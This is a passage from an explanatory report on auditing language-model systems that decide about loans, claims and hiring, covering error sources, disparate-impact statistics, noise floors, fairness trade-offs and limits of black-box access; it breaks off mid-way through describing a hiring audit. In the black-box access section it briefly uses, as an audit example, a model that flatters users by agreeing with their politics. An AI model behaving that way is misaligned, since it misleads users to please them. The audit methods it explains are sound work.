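# Auditing language model decisions that affect customers, and disclosing what is not understood about the models

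## What an audit of a language model's decisions involves

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Firms now use these models to help decide whether to lend, pay an insurance claim, grant a refund, close an account or interview a job applicant. In an audit, someone systematically checks these decisions against stated criteria and reports the result. Auditing is an old practice in accounting, but auditing AI is recent and its methods are unsettled. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed procedures or standards for audits that certify compliance.

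The provider is the company that makes the language model. The deployer is the firm that uses it to make or support decisions. The person affected is the customer or applicant, who usually never sees the model. Decisions come from the configured system, which consists of the model, its prompt (the written instructions and data it receives), its output format, the thresholds applied to its answers and the human steps around it. Two lenders can build very different configured systems from the same model, so a finding about one lender does not necessarily hold for the other.

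### Where firms use language models to decide about customers

The best figures come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, and 56% of the systems they reported are generative AI, the family that includes language models. Four in five firms had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own, but only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% had or planned agents that would approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings rest on 105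 full responses and describe only the participating firms.

The firms say that the software usually makes a recommendation and a person decides. They don't say how often the person decides differently. A lender whose staff confirm 99 out of 100 recommendations could truthfully describe its system as decision support.

Other evidence mixes language models with older kinds of AI. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 74% of industry respondents had AI customer support at pilot stage or beyond, 58% had AI fraud detection and 54% had AI credit risk modelling, but lenders modelled credit risk with statistics long before language models existed. The two are also easy to confuse at State Bank of India. Mint's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of MSME loans* (2026) describes small-business lending in which a rule engine combines tax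 filings, bank data and credit scores, and nothing in the article suggests that a language model makes the assessment. The bank does use language models to process cheques of up to ₹10,000, about a quarter of its cheque volume.

In the United States, Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* found that large banks have been slower to bring AI into credit underwriting than into customer service, while online lenders such as Upstart and OppFi use it heavily in lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, evidently expects its use in credit decisions to grow. OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners that covers mainly generative and agentic systems, lists credit decisioning first among AI uses. (The document calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026.) In corporate lending, Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting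 Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes tools that read financial statements and draft credit memoranda, which banks often use without formally adding them to their credit policy or model inventory. Uses missing from these records are hard for a bank to report.

These figures count firms and systems. They do not show how many people firms refused last year with the help of a language model, or how many of those refusals were mistaken. Even counts of firms are scarce for insurance claims, refunds and account closures.

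### One application, from form to appeal

Suppose a US lender receives 2,000 applications for small loans in three months. One comes from a self-employed electrician who wants $4,000. The lender's software gathers her application form, bank statements and credit-bureau file, and pastes them as text into a standard prompt, which contains the lender's rules and a request for a score from 0 to 100, with reasons. The model writes a paragraph containing the score. A small program, the parser, extracts the score, and the system recommends approval if it is 60 or above. A loan officer sees the recommendation and may overrule it. If the lender refuses the loan, the electrician receives an adverse action notice, the letter in which a US lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and she may ask the lender to look again.

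| Stage | An error that can enter | The record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | The file contains someone else's missed payment, or two missing statements look like two months without income | A copy of the data as it stood that day, with the source of each item |
| Prompt | The template favours "steady employment", which counts against the self-employed; a very long file loses its last pages | The full text sent to the model, and the template's version number |
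| Model output | The model mistakes a transfer between her own accounts for a debt, or scores the same file 64 on one run and 57 on the next | The raw answer, the exact model version and settings, and repeat runs |
| Parsing | The program picks up the wrong number, or turns an answer it cannot read into a refusal | The raw answer beside the extracted value, and a count of unreadable answers |
| Threshold | The lender chose 60 for an older model version whose scores ran higher | A dated history of the threshold, with reasons for each change |
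| Human step | The officer confirms every recommendation within seconds | Time spent, what the screen showed, and how often and in which direction officers overruled |
| Notice | The letter names a reason that played no part in the refusal | The letter, linked to the decision record, and a rerun with the named fact altered |
| Appeal | The reviewer feeds the same wrong data to the same model | Who decided, what new facts they considered, and how many appeals succeeded |

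Some of these errors are unrelated to the quality of the model. If the parser fails on 3% of the model's answers and treats each failure as a refusal, 60 of the 2,000 applicants are refused a loan because of a formatting problem. Applicants with complicated finances would be overrepresented among the 60 if their cases tend to produce long and untidy answers.

Supervisors have begun to ask for records of this kind. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists keeping records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions among the practices banks should consider. Reuters reports in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) that US regulators are asking banks whether they can track and audit what their agents decide. Even good records miss one entry in the table. If the electrician's file went through once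 and scored 57, the log won't show that it might have scored 64, so somebody has to run the file again to find out.

### Why a language model differs from a credit score

A traditional credit score uses a fixed list of inputs. A simple scorecard assigns points for, say, years at the same address, missed payments and the share of a credit limit in use, then adds them up. Anyone with the scorecard can recompute the electrician's score by hand and tell her which item lowered it the most. Newer machine-learning scores combine their inputs in ways that are harder to follow, but the list of inputs is still finite.

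A language model has no such list. It takes in the whole prompt, so her spelling, the order of her documents or the wording of a bank transaction could each change the answer, and nobody can say beforehand which will. This is an example of a gap in understanding, meaning something about a model's behaviour that neither its provider nor outside researchers can yet explain or reliably predict.

A gap in understanding a model is different from secrecy or inattention. If a provider knows what text it trained the model on but won't say, a contract or a court could force it to disclose that. Inattention can be partly fixed too. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that when the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms in 2024, nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. A firm can fix some of that by asking its supplier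 better questions. Neither remedy helps when the provider doesn't understand the model's behavior either. Suppose the electrician's score drops from 64 to 57 when two of her bank statements are swapped. The provider could open every file it has and still be unable to explain the drop.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and it withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC's November framework for examiners partly fills the gap. It tells them to apply more scrutiny where a failure would do more damage, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026)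 lists the reversibility of a decision and the ability to trace an output as factors they may weigh. The framework creates no new requirements, so a bank that screens loans with a language model can expect questions from its supervisor but has no fixed testing standard to meet.

### Audits, benchmarks, monitoring and oversight

People use the word "audit" loosely. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define it as a systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria, and they include risk assessments before launch and continuing monitoring. Lam and colleagues define it more strictly, as an independent evaluation against public criteria that ends in a definite result, such as pass or fail. They treat risk assessments as separate because these produce an open-ended list of concerns. The stricter definition serves the electrician better, because a failed criterion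 is hard for the lender to explain away, while a list of concerns doesn't commit the lender to anything in particular.

A provider's benchmark measures how well the model answers a standard set of test questions before any lender uses it. It is relevant to only one of the eight stages in the table, and even there the test used different prompts and data from the lender's.

Monitoring tracks the live system every day and is the quickest way to notice a recent drop in approvals. Its weakness is that the deployer chooses what to watch. When the FCA tested firms' AI systems in 2026, it found that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as the systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

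The audit also has to examine human oversight, because it is part of the configured system. A loan officer sees one file at a time, so she cannot tell that the system refuses one group more often than another, and she may not notice that she has agreed with it 200 times in a row.

### Who audits, and what they can see

An internal auditor works for the firm under audit. A commissioned auditor is an outsider whom the firm hires and pays; Cen and Alur call this an external audit. They reserve "third-party" for auditors the firm did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, which are independent in the ordinary sense.

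Experts disagree about whether a paid auditor can be independent. Lam and colleagues argue that one can, given strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. Possible safeguards include banning auditors from selling the client other services, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having the government choose the auditor. All six researchers list an affiliation with BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, so they have a stake in the answer, though clients have long paid for financial audits too. The researchers do not consider investigations by outsiders without formal access to be audits in the conventional sense, though they accept that these can expose real faults and shame a firm into fixing them.

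Auditors can have different degrees of access to a system. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read the outputs but can't see the system's internal workings. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this much, because it exposes no trade secrets, the same test works on many different models, and an auditor can run it before launch. The evidence it produces can also undeniably be attributed to the system under test. Gray-box access adds some internal figures, such as the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, which could show how close the electrician came to a different score. Deeper access includes the training data and the model's internal workings. Black-box tests have limits that statisticians can state exactly, and Cen and Alur add that these tests don't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

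Customer decisions are hard to audit in practice because the deployer often rents the model. Lewis Silkin reports that outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms rate as highly material. A lender that rents a model usually has little more than black-box access to it, and cannot give an auditor more access than it has. The lender does control the other items in the table: the prompt, the parser, the threshold, the officers' overrides, the letters and the appeals. A commissioned auditor may therefore be able to examine all of these in full, but the model only from outside. A journalist can at best submit applications and read the replies. Some firms are trying to get more access and information through their contracts, and Lewis Silkin lists audit rights, disclosure of a model's limitations and the handling of model updates among the points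 they now negotiate.

### Scope, criteria and evidence

The first step is to set the scope, which should include more than the model itself. For the lender, a workable scope would be the screening of all small-loan applications from July to September, starting when the form arrives and ending when any appeal is over. Lam and colleagues suggest that the auditor map the system through a questionnaire or staff interviews before judging anything.

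The next step is to set the criteria, which must be conditions that an auditor can observe and answer with a clear yes or no, such as "Officers shall open the bank statements before confirming a refusal" rather than "The system shall be fair." New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools, and Lam and colleagues wrote criteria for these audits that cover the statistics on group outcomes, the governance of the tool and the firm's own risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the statistics. They added the rest because a firm's figures may not be reliable if nobody there is answerable for bias, and one criterion requires proof that the responsible person can actually influence changes to the product. All of these criteria would apply to lending with little change.

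The auditor can then gather evidence through direct assessment, which means running the tests, or through indirect verification, which means checking the paperwork for tests the lender ran, questioning staff and perhaps watching someone repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues built their procedure on indirect verification, which costs less and keeps auditors from having to evaluate their own work, though they concede that direct testing better prevents auditors from approving a system without proper scrutiny. With a language model, the case for some direct testing seems stronger than they acknowledge. An auditor who reviews only the lender's tests relies on the lender's guesses about which details in a file might sway the model, and those guesses are unreliable when the model is poorly understood.

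### Measuring differences between groups

The best-known audit tests check for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected group produces worse outcomes for that group, whether or not anyone intended it. The basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Suppose the lender has 1,200 applicants in group A and 800 in group B, and the system recommends approval for 720 in group A and 400 in group B. The selection rates are 60% for group A and 50% for group B.

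The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, here 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 indicates possible discrimination, so the lender's model passes. The rule comes from hiring and has no special standing in lending, but it is a familiar benchmark.

The loan officers overrule some recommendations in both directions, and final approvals come to 744 in group A (62%) and 384 in group B (48%). The ratio falls to 0.77, below the threshold. The same 2,000 files therefore pass or fail depending on whether the auditor counts recommendations or loans. This is why Lam and colleagues require a firm to justify its choice of favourable outcome. Their example is a hiring tool that spreads candidates over several pages. Recruiters mostly contact the people on page one, so a sensible measure would have to take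 account of who appears there. The same problem arises at a lender whose officers work through applications in order of score.

The ratio can also make a large difference in refusals look small when most people are approved. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the impact ratio is 0.84, which looks acceptable, yet the second group is refused four times as often. Calculating the ratio requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Lenders often have no record of an applicant's race and have to estimate it, so the auditor should ask how they did so.

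### Testing everything else

Decisions can treat groups equally and still be bad. A lender that decided all 2,000 applications by coin toss could expect an impact ratio close to 1. Consumer Reports therefore includes accuracy, reliability and the quality of redress, as well as bias, among its twelve criteria for AI in consumer finance.

Correctness is hard to measure because the lender learns in time which borrowers repaid, but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor can still draw a sample of files and compare each fact in the model's answer with the documents. State Bank of India's control unit similarly samples cheques that the bank's AI has processed.

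To test consistency, an auditor runs identical applications again. If 80 of the 2,000 recommendations change on the second run, the system has a noise floor of 4%, which is the share of outcomes that change even when the input stays the same. If the auditor then alters one detail, such as the applicant's name, and 4% of outcomes change, there is not yet any evidence that the detail affects the recommendations.

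The reasons in the refusal letter need a separate test, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision. The auditor needs to check whether the stated reason is a faithful explanation, one that matches what produced the decision. If the letter cites the electrician's short credit history, the auditor can lengthen the history in a copy of her file, change nothing else, and run the copy through the model several times. If the score stays the same, the auditor has reason to doubt the letter's explanation.

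The number of appeals can be a misleading measure of how well an appeal process works. Suppose that 40 people appealed out of the 872 applicants whom the lender finally refused. The other 832 may have accepted the decision, or they may never have understood that they could challenge it. A better test is for auditors to plant known errors, such as another person's missed payment, in a set of trial files, send the files through the appeal process, and count how many errors the reviewers catch.

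### Failure, report, remedy and re-audit

The auditor has to decide what counts as failure before seeing the results. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that starts from a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Weak evidence favours the lender if the auditor presumes that it complies, but the lender has to prove its compliance if the auditor presumes the opposite. The cut-off for rejecting the presumption determines how often a sound system fails by chance and how often a faulty one passes.

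Lam and colleagues ask that the published report show, at a minimum, whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. They say most auditing work never reaches the public, often because the client's contract forbids it.

Their procedure ends with a certificate, which doesn't help anyone who has already been refused. A remedy has to fix the system and reopen past decisions. If the parser recorded 60 unreadable answers as refusals, the lender should find those 60 people and decide their applications again, which it can do only if it kept the raw answers.

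An annual audit can easily describe a system that is no longer in use. A scorecard stays the same until the lender changes it, but the provider of a rented model may replace the model within months, and rewording one sentence of the prompt creates a new configured system. As a cheaper safeguard between full audits, the lender can rerun a fixed set of trial applications after every change to the model, prompt, parser or threshold. If the results change by more than the noise floor, the old audit no longer covers the system and the lender needs a new one.

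## What statistics and formal proofs say an audit can show

An impact ratio calculated from three months of applications depends partly on who happened to apply. Different people would apply next quarter, so the ratio would change even if the lender changed nothing. An auditor therefore has to know how much the ratio could vary by chance before drawing conclusions from it.

### Significance and the four-fifths rule

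Suppose the lender approves 660 of the 1,200 applicants in group A and 376 of the 800 in group B. The approval rates are 55% and 47%, and the impact ratio is 0.47 / 0.55 = 0.85, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule. To see whether chance could explain the eight-point gap, the auditor calculates its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying approval rate. The lender approved 51.8% of all applicants, so the standard error is

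√(0.518 × 0.482 × (1/1,200 + 1/800)) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The actual gap is about 3.5 times as large. Chance would produce a gap of that size, in one direction or the other, less than once in 2,000 quarters.

Suppose a small branch approved 11 of 20 applicants in group A and 4 of 10 in group B. The ratio of its approval rates is 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73, which fails the rule. But if those 15 approvals were assigned at random among the 30 applicants, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 70% of the time. One more approval in group B would have raised the ratio to 0.91.

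The lender therefore passes the rule despite strong evidence against it, while the branch fails on almost no evidence. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, allowed for both cases in the hiring test guidelines that set out the rule. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers (EEOC, 1978). Firms that quote only the 0.8 threshold leave out these qualifications.

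*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* finds that the rule can make many mistakes in both directions. The rule flags a lender when one group's approval rate is less than 0.8 times the other's. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each group. If the true approval rate is 50% for both, the rule will flag the lender more than 10% of the time. If the true rates are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76, the lender will still pass more than a third of the time.

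Courts and regulators have no single standard of significance either. Lorman's *Evaluating the statistical and economic significance of statistical evidence* cites a 1993 case, Lopez v. Laborers, in which a US appeals court held that judges should reject chance as the explanation only if the difference exceeds three standard deviations. The lender's gap would exceed that threshold. New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools call for enough data to be "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't define key elements of that requirement.

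A significant gap can also be small. For a lender with a million applicants, split evenly between two groups, a half-point gap is five standard errors wide. Significance also doesn't show what caused the gap. The eight-point gap could come from differences in income, from the words "steady employment" in the prompt, or from the loan officers.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the EEOC sent a final rule to the White House for review, which would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines. The withdrawal is projected to take effect in January 2027. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact, because that liability comes from the Civil Rights Act itself. The calculations would also remain useful. National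 Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that a large disparity the firm can't explain can also be circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination.

### How many applications an audit needs

An audit that finds no significant gap is reassuring only if it would probably have found one. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size when the gap is real. Auditors commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a two-point gap between approval rates near 50%, the number of people needed in each group is

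(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. Even if its applicants were evenly divided between the groups, the lender, with 2,000 applications a quarter, would need nearly two and a half years to collect that many. It would probably have changed its model by then. With one quarter's data, it would detect a two-point gap only about one time in seven.

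The small branch is in a much worse position. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 22 points in favour of group B to 52 points against it. If the auditor presumes that the branch complies, these figures give no reason to think otherwise. If the auditor instead presumes that it does not comply, an approach Cen and Alur also consider, the branch could not prove that it does.

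Paired tests need far fewer cases because they remove the differences between applicants, which cause most of the variation in loan decisions. An auditor runs the same file twice with one fact changed, as in the name-based experiments common in hiring research, and counts only the files whose outcome changes. Suppose 4% of files go from approval to refusal when the auditor replaces a name typical of group A with one typical of group B, and 2% go the other way. The net gap is two percentage points, as before, but about 1,200 files, each run twice, are enough to detect it with 80% power.

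*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of how much variation pairing can remove. The researchers ran invented applications through language models under different names, and differences between the applications accounted for 77% to 100% of the variation in scores. They caution that this share is high partly because they deliberately wrote strong, weak and borderline cases.

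A paired test, though, detects only whether the name itself changes the recommendation. If the lender's preference for "steady employment" excludes more people in group B, that preference affects an application the same way under either name, so the test won't detect the disparity. To learn how the two groups actually fare, an auditor still needs a large sample of real decisions.

### Comparing six groups with the noise floor

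AgentFairBench covers hiring, lending and medical triage. Its 48 profiles contain no demographic information apart from the name. The researchers submit each profile under six kinds of name, typical of white, black and Hispanic men and women, and compare the model's answers. The six versions of one profile form a matched set.

An obvious measure of disparity is the spread within each matched set, meaning the highest of the six scores minus the lowest. Because the model's scores vary from run to run, the spread has to be compared with a noise floor. Morla and colleagues prove that the average difference between two runs of an identical file, an obvious choice, is the wrong noise floor for this comparison.

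Roll two dice and note the difference between them, then roll six and note the difference between the highest and the lowest. The second difference will usually be larger although all the dice are alike. In general, if k scores come independently from one distribution, and F(x) is the probability that a score is at most x, the expected spread is

∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx.

Adding another score can widen the spread between the highest and lowest scores but never narrow it. For normally distributed noise, the expected spread is 2.534 standard deviations for six scores and 1.128 for two, a ratio of about 2.25. If two runs of the electrician's unchanged file differ by 4 points on average, the auditor should expect a spread of about 9 points across six names even when names have no effect on the model's scores.

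Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose the system randomly refuses a certain file one time in ten. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will include a disagreement 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

Morla and colleagues made this mistake themselves in an earlier draft. They reported a spread about 2.4 times the noise floor and interpreted it as substantial disparity, but noise alone would produce a spread of 2.25 times the floor. In their later data, the uncorrected method put 32 of 40 comparisons above the noise floor, and the corrected method put 10 above it.

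An auditor can correct the comparison by estimating the spread that six identical applications would produce, either by multiplying the two-run difference by 2.25 or by using repeated runs. Morla and colleagues prefer repeated runs because that method doesn't assume the noise is bell-shaped. It requires at least two runs of every file, and it fails when the model nearly always gives the same answer, because the noise floor then approaches zero and the ratio becomes meaningless.

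The auditor can also run a randomization test, which needs no noise floor. If names don't matter, the six labels in a matched set are interchangeable. The auditor shuffles the labels within each set, recalculates each group's average score across all sets, and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. After 10,000 shuffles, the auditor counts how often the shuffled gap was at least as large as the real one. The test has to compare group averages because shuffling labels doesn't change the highest or lowest score within a set, so a test on the spread within each set would never detect anything.

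The two methods detect different things. A model might take one point off every application from one group, which is too little to widen the spread noticeably but consistent enough for the shuffles to reveal. It might also produce wide spreads in which a different group comes last each time, which is not evidence that any group is at a disadvantage.

Morla and colleagues analysed 7,909 decisions by three of Anthropic's models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, covering 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt style. Among the 23 combinations with a usable noise floor, the median spread was 0.88 times what noise alone would produce. Two combinations, both with Llama, clearly exceeded the noise, but the randomization test showed no consistent order among the groups in either.

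The randomization test found a consistent order in four hiring combinations. One or two false alarms would be normal in 34 tests at the 5% level, but these four results survived a standard correction for multiple tests. The highest and lowest groups differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Names typical of white men scored lowest in all four, the reverse of what such audits usually look for. Morla and colleagues offer no explanation and consider this finding the most likely to fail in a replication. One of the four combinations also fell below the four-fifths threshold, with a ratio of 0.77.

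None of the lending combinations showed a consistent difference, which is reasonably good evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. Most of the lending tests on Haiku used twelve loan profiles with three runs of each. That gives a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of the model's own noise, but only a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. Haiku also approved 94% of the borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama approved 56%, so its result is more informative about the effect of names.

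For a lender, the method is probably more useful than the findings. A full run of 1,080 decisions on Haiku cost about $2.20. Morla and colleagues recommend testing 36 profiles three times each, which would detect the 0.5 shift 97% of the time. The lender would have to use its own prompt and realistic files. The study's profiles are 40 to 75 words long, much shorter than a real application with bank statements, and Morla and colleagues warn against treating a pass on their benchmark as clearance to deploy.

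### Why fairness criteria conflict

Equal approval rates are only one possible standard. Suppose the lender tries to refuse applicants who would default. The base rate is the share of a group's applicants who would default. The lender's precision is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, its miss rate is the share of would-be defaulters it approves, and its false positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay but are refused. It seems reasonable to ask that precision, miss rate and false positive rate be the same in every group.

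Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is generally impossible when base rates differ. The four quantities obey an identity:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate).

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, the last two factors are equal, so the groups' false positive rates must differ if their base rates do. For example, two groups of 1,000 applicants might have base rates of 50% and 30%. These rates are far higher than an ordinary lender would see, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

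| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Would-be defaulters the lender refuses | 400 | 240 |
| Good borrowers the lender refuses | 100 | 60 |
| Precision | 400 / 500 = 80% | 240 / 300 = 80% |
| Miss rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 60 / 300 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 60 / 700 = about 9% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 70% |

The same share of refused applicants would have defaulted in each group, and the lender refuses the same share of would-be defaulters in each. Yet a good borrower in group C is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group D. The lender also fails the four-fifths rule, because group C's approval rate is 0.71 times group D's. At more ordinary default rates of 10% and 5%, the lender would refuse about 2.2% and 1.1% of good borrowers, so the rate would still be twice as high in one group.

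Chouldechova's work grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With rates that far apart, both claims could be true. Northpointe could not have equalised the rate of mistaken high-risk ratings without making the ratings less accurate for one group than the other, or changing the share of reoffenders the score missed in each group.

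*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that express a probability. Such scores can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups being compared have equal base rates or the system can predict every outcome perfectly. The first condition is calibration within each group, which means that among people given a 20% risk of default, 20% do default, whichever group they belong to. The second is that people who would repay receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who would default also receive the same average score in both groups.

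The reasoning takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its good borrowers and y the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and therefore (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y).

If two groups have different values of p but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that every good borrower gets a score of zero and every defaulter a score of one. No lender can predict that accurately. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

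The proof applies however the scores are calculated, whether by a language model, a traditional scorecard or a loan officer. An auditor can't fault the lender for failing to meet all of the criteria at once, but can ask it to choose one and explain why before the results are in. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which to choose.

### What an auditor can learn from queries alone

All the tests so far need only the system's inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this isn't enough, mainly because a finite number of queries can't, without further assumptions, guarantee anything about a system whose workings the auditor can't see. A query can reveal a fault, but the system may still have faults even if every answer the auditor gets is good.

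Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 of a lender's real applications at random, reruns them and finds no serious errors. If the auditor assumes that next quarter's applications will resemble these and that the system will stay the same, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors will be below 0.3%. This limit on the average error rate is useful, but a rate just under 0.3% would still mean about six serious errors among the next 2,000 applicants. The result also doesn't show how the system will treat an applicant whose file is unlike any of the 1,000.

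Casper and colleagues have other objections to black-box audits. Auditors have to guess which inputs to try, so their expectations shape the results. They can't separately examine parts of a system, such as a filter that changes the model's answers. A model may pass simple statistical tests of discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A firm can in principle pass a black-box test while treating its real customers differently from the auditors.

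They therefore want auditors to have white-box access, which would let them inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it experimentally. In one example, an auditor checks whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. The only evidence against this that queries can provide is more examples of even-handed answers. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal state records which side the user is on. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to suit the user. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which would help auditors decide where to look.

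Providers object that such access could leak valuable technology. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work through a restricted connection or on the provider's premises, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make a remote connection both flexible and secure.

Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, but they are more doubtful about what other kinds of access add. The same training data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so studying how a provider built a model can't establish how the finished model treats applicants. Black-box tests examine the finished model directly. They work better on software than on people, who can misrepresent how they usually decide when they know they are being watched. Cen and Alur overstate the case when they say such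 tests are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, because that holds only if the auditor tests the same configured system that handles customers.

Later work has strengthened the practical case for black-box tests but has not removed the limit. Morla and colleagues detected differences of less than three points in 100 using only queries. They also cite Hartmann and co-authors, who reached a target level of accuracy with up to 40 times fewer queries than a standard sampling method. Using fewer queries makes it easier to estimate average behaviour, but tests can still miss rare failures. Morla and colleagues also cite Madigan and co-authors, who simulated credit scoring by several cooperating agents and found bias that no single agent accounted for, so looking inside one model would not have been enough to find it.

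The level of access an auditor needs depends on the claim. The decision records alone can establish that the lender approved 55% of one group and 47% of another. Black-box access is enough to establish that changing a name rarely changes the model's recommendation. Queries cannot establish that a name could never change it, and white-box methods probably cannot either, since Casper and colleagues describe the thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge. A lender that promises customers this is claiming more than any current audit could confirm.

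### Premises that proofs cannot check

Every result above depends on assumptions that someone has to check against the actual system. The standard error of 2.3 points is correct only if the lender's decisions are independent. If a parser fault turned a whole day's applications from one town into refusals, those decisions would not be independent, and the real uncertainty would be larger. The randomization test is valid only if the six versions of a file differ only in the name. If the provider updated the model after the auditor had run three of the six names, the auditor could mistake the effect of the update for discrimination.

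The fairness identity requires the default rate among all applicants. The lender can only estimate this rate because it includes applicants who were refused. An estimate based on past lending may carry forward past discrimination. If the estimate is wrong, the identity still holds, but the false positive rates the auditor calculates from the estimate will also be wrong.

A proof also cannot determine which errors matter most. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. In the example with groups C and D, the lender could refuse fewer good borrowers in group C by accepting more defaults there, or it could keep its losses down and leave those borrowers with twice the risk of refusal. The identity gives the size of that trade-off, but the lender or its regulator has to decide who should bear the harm.

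## Experiments that change one fact about the applicant

The lender's eight-point gap in approvals has several possible causes. A paired test can isolate one of them by submitting the same application twice with a single fact changed. Social scientists call this test a correspondence audit when the changed fact, usually a name, signals race or gender.

### From employers to language models

Social scientists have run correspondence audits for at least fifty years, originally to study human decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two experiments that shaped later audits of hiring models. In the first, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Employers called back applicants with distinctively white names 50% more often than those with distinctively black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose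 and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so field researchers have to compare averages over many applications. A language model normally keeps no memory between separate requests, so an auditor can submit the same file under any number of names and compare the answers directly.

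Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, did this with real applications for teaching jobs, which they obtained from a Texas school district through a public records request. Their audit had five steps:

1. They kept the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded interview, and transcribed the interviews.
2. They wrote a prompt that gave the model the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript, and asked for a summary and a hiring score from 1 to 5.
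3. They made eight copies of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and changed the name, the pronouns and other signs of race or gender to match.
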